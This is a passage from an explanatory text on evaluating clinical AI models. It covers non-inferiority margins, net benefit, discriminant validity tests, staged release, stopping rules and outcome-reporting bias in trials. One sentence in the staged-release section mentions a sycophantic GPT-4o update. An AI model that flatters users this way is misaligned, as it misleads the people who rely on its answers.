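Suppose doctors miss a disease in 200 of 2,000 patients who have it (10%), and a model misses it in 220 of another 2,000 (11%). The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 2.9. These data show that the model is non-inferior if the researchers chose a margin of 3 points, but not if they chose 2.

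The result of the Swedish mammography trial also depended on the choice of margin. The trial's confidence interval extended to 18% more interval cancers, so it would not have established non-inferiority with a margin of 15% instead of 20%.

A margin should be the largest loss worth accepting for the model's other benefits, such as halving the time radiologists spend reading scans. A sponsor can make success easier by choosing a wide margin, so researchers should register the margin and their reason for choosing it before the test. Halving the margin requires about four times as many patients.

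Small declines that each pass a non-inferiority test can add up to a serious one. If a hospital replaces its model five times, and each new version's miss rate is one percentage point higher than the last, every replacement may pass a test with a 3-point margin. The final model's miss rate will be five points higher than the original's. Comparing each version with the original, as well as with the version it replaces, would reveal this.

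### Weighting errors by severity

Net benefit puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale. For n patients,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

where p is the decision threshold, the lowest risk at which a doctor would treat a patient. The last factor comes from the choice the doctor faces exactly at the threshold. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H the harm of treating someone who is healthy. At the threshold, treating and not treating are equally good, so pB = (1 − p)H, and H/B = p/(1 − p). A doctor who treats at a 5% risk is accepting up to 19 needless treatments for each ill patient treated.

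The better of two models can depend on this threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold: true / false positives | 95 / 300 | 80 / 160 |
| Net benefit | 0.095 − 0.300/19 = 0.079 | 0.080 − 0.160/19 = 0.072 |
| 25% threshold: true / false positives | 70 / 120 | 65 / 60 |
| Net benefit | 0.070 − 0.120/3 = 0.030 | 0.065 − 0.060/3 = 0.045 |

Model A is better if the treatment is a harmless pill, and Model B if it is risky surgery. Treating everyone would have a net benefit of 0.053 at the 5% threshold and −0.2 at the 25% threshold, so both models are better than using no model.

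The same reasoning applies to the earlier comparison, in which Cao and colleagues' model found 45 more cases than the radiologists but raised 173 more false alarms. The model has the higher net benefit if missing a case is more than 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold below about 21%. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, but few patients with a dangerous disease would weight them that way.

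People will disagree about the right threshold, so researchers can report net benefit over a range of thresholds. They should choose that range in advance, or a sponsor could show only the part where its model does better. Net benefit can still omit some effects, such as the harm to other patients if a model makes doctors less careful.

### Testing what a model predicts

Weighting cannot fix a model that predicts the wrong thing. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a test for this problem that researchers can run before a model goes into use. They name one or more acceptable outcomes and an outcome the model should not predict, such as race. They convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome, using cases set aside for that purpose. Then, for each person in a separate sample, they rank the outcomes from best predicted to worst.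 The model passes if the unacceptable outcome ranks worse than chance would explain.

Coston tried this test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission-test scores and undergraduate grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 46% of students and the best-predicted for 2%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A version that Coston trained to hide race also failed.

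The 91% figure is less striking than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. A score with no information would give every student a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median first-year grades, so it would predict race better than grades for 93% of students. The AUROC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, supports the concern more convincingly. It was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades.

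Failing the test is inconclusive because the sample may be too small. Coston also examined COMPAS, a commercial score of defendants' risk of reoffending, and could not establish that it predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25. Even if COMPAS had passed, re-arrest might still be a poor measure of crime.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The paper recommends that developers define the ability they want to measure, separate it from other abilities and analyse models' errors. For example, a reasoning test that rejects correct answers because they are in the wrong format partly measures whether a model follows formatting instructions.

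### Silent trials, staged release and stopping rules

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on its current patients but hides the output from staff. Tuttle and colleagues studied sepsis scores this way in Boston. A silent trial can reveal missing data, unfamiliar patients and too many false alarms without putting anyone at risk, but it can't show how doctors will respond to the output. In the radiotherapy example, a silent trial would have found the model's predictions correct, because doctors would have kept treating the patients the model predicted would die.

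The next step is to release the model to a few doctors or users, and then to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from an unexpected fault, but a small release can easily miss rare harms. If none of the first 1,000 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 people in every million. Staged release also fails if nobody measures the relevant harm, as when OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group before releasing it to everyone.

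Monitoring needs stopping rules because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If researchers test for a difference at the 5% level ten times as the data come in, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Group sequential tests keep the overall chance at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each check. In simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues used these tests to check for deterioration ten times, but tested for improvement only at the end. With this design, a company can stop a harmful change early but can't declare success based on a chance improvement partway through.

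Each stage takes time, and patients may go without a useful tool in the meantime. A hospital can reasonably move faster with a scheduling assistant than with a model that decides who receives radiotherapy.

### What reporting standards ask for

CONSORT is a guideline for reporting randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for trials of AI. Among other things, it asks researchers to report:

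- which version of the model they used
- how they chose the input data and handled poor or missing data
- how much skill the users needed
- how the model's output contributed to decisions
- what errors the model made and how the researchers found them

DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage, when a few clinicians first use a system with real patients. Its reporting items include who the users were, how often they followed the advice, whether the developers changed the system during the study, and what errors or harms occurred.

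Trials follow the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline unevenly. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, found that 19 trials reported 65% of the guideline's items on average. All 19 stated what the AI was for, but only 12 identified its version, and only 2 reported an analysis of the AI's errors or justified not doing one. Without an error analysis, readers can't tell whether a model's mistakes were minor or serious.

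None of the 14 items addresses whether the outcome matters to patients, so a trial could meet all of them and still measure only the quality of doctors' notes.

### The case against adding or changing outcomes

The main objection to these remedies is that they give sponsors more results to choose from. A company whose model fails on its registered outcome could then claim that another measure is more meaningful. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 13,238 completed trials and found that changing the primary outcome after a trial ended was associated with reporting a significant result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 82 major discrepancies, 54 of which favoured statistically significant results.

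The objection is strongest for outcomes that can turn a failure into a success and much weaker for guardrails. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that adding a guardrail does not raise the risk of falsely approving a change, because every guardrail is one more test the change has to pass. For example, a sponsor gains nothing by adding a count of missed strokes that can only block its model.

For other changes, researchers can date the revision, justify it and report the new outcome beside the original. Suppose a hospital registers diagnostic accuracy as its primary outcome and then learns that the same model has missed strokes in young patients elsewhere. If it adds missed strokes as an outcome before looking at its own results, and reports both measures, readers lose no information. If it makes the same change after finding that the model failed on accuracy, readers should treat the new result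 as a reason for another trial.

CONSORT permits changes if researchers declare and explain them, and Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct reporting. Prieto and colleagues also say that a discrepancy alone does not establish bias, and that its timing, justification and openness matter.

Researchers seldom follow these rules. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* examined 466 publications and found that the primary outcomes differed wholly or partly from the registered ones in 222. Only four publications gave specific reasons. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* found reasons more often, but still for only 56 of 202 discrepancies, in studies that track health outcomes before and after a change. Dated revisions answer the objection only if journals refuse to publish papers with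 undeclared changes.

### Evidence that registration works

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 30 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease published before 2000 with 25 published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) but in only 2 of the later ones (8%).

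Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose a primary outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have looked similar to the rate before 2000.

Registration may not explain the whole fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have contributed. For example, promising new heart drugs may have become scarcer, or better routine care may have left less room for improvement. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative, that later trials more often compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos hardly changed.

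Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) compared registered trials with each other in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*. Of 389 trials, 130 had changed their primary outcome, and these reported effects 16% larger on average than the rest. But when the researchers excluded trials with more than two groups, the difference shrank to 4% and was no longer significant. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* found smaller effects in trials registered in advance, though these were also better conducted in other ways.

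These studies suggest that registration reduces false successes, but they do not test whether researchers registered the right outcome.
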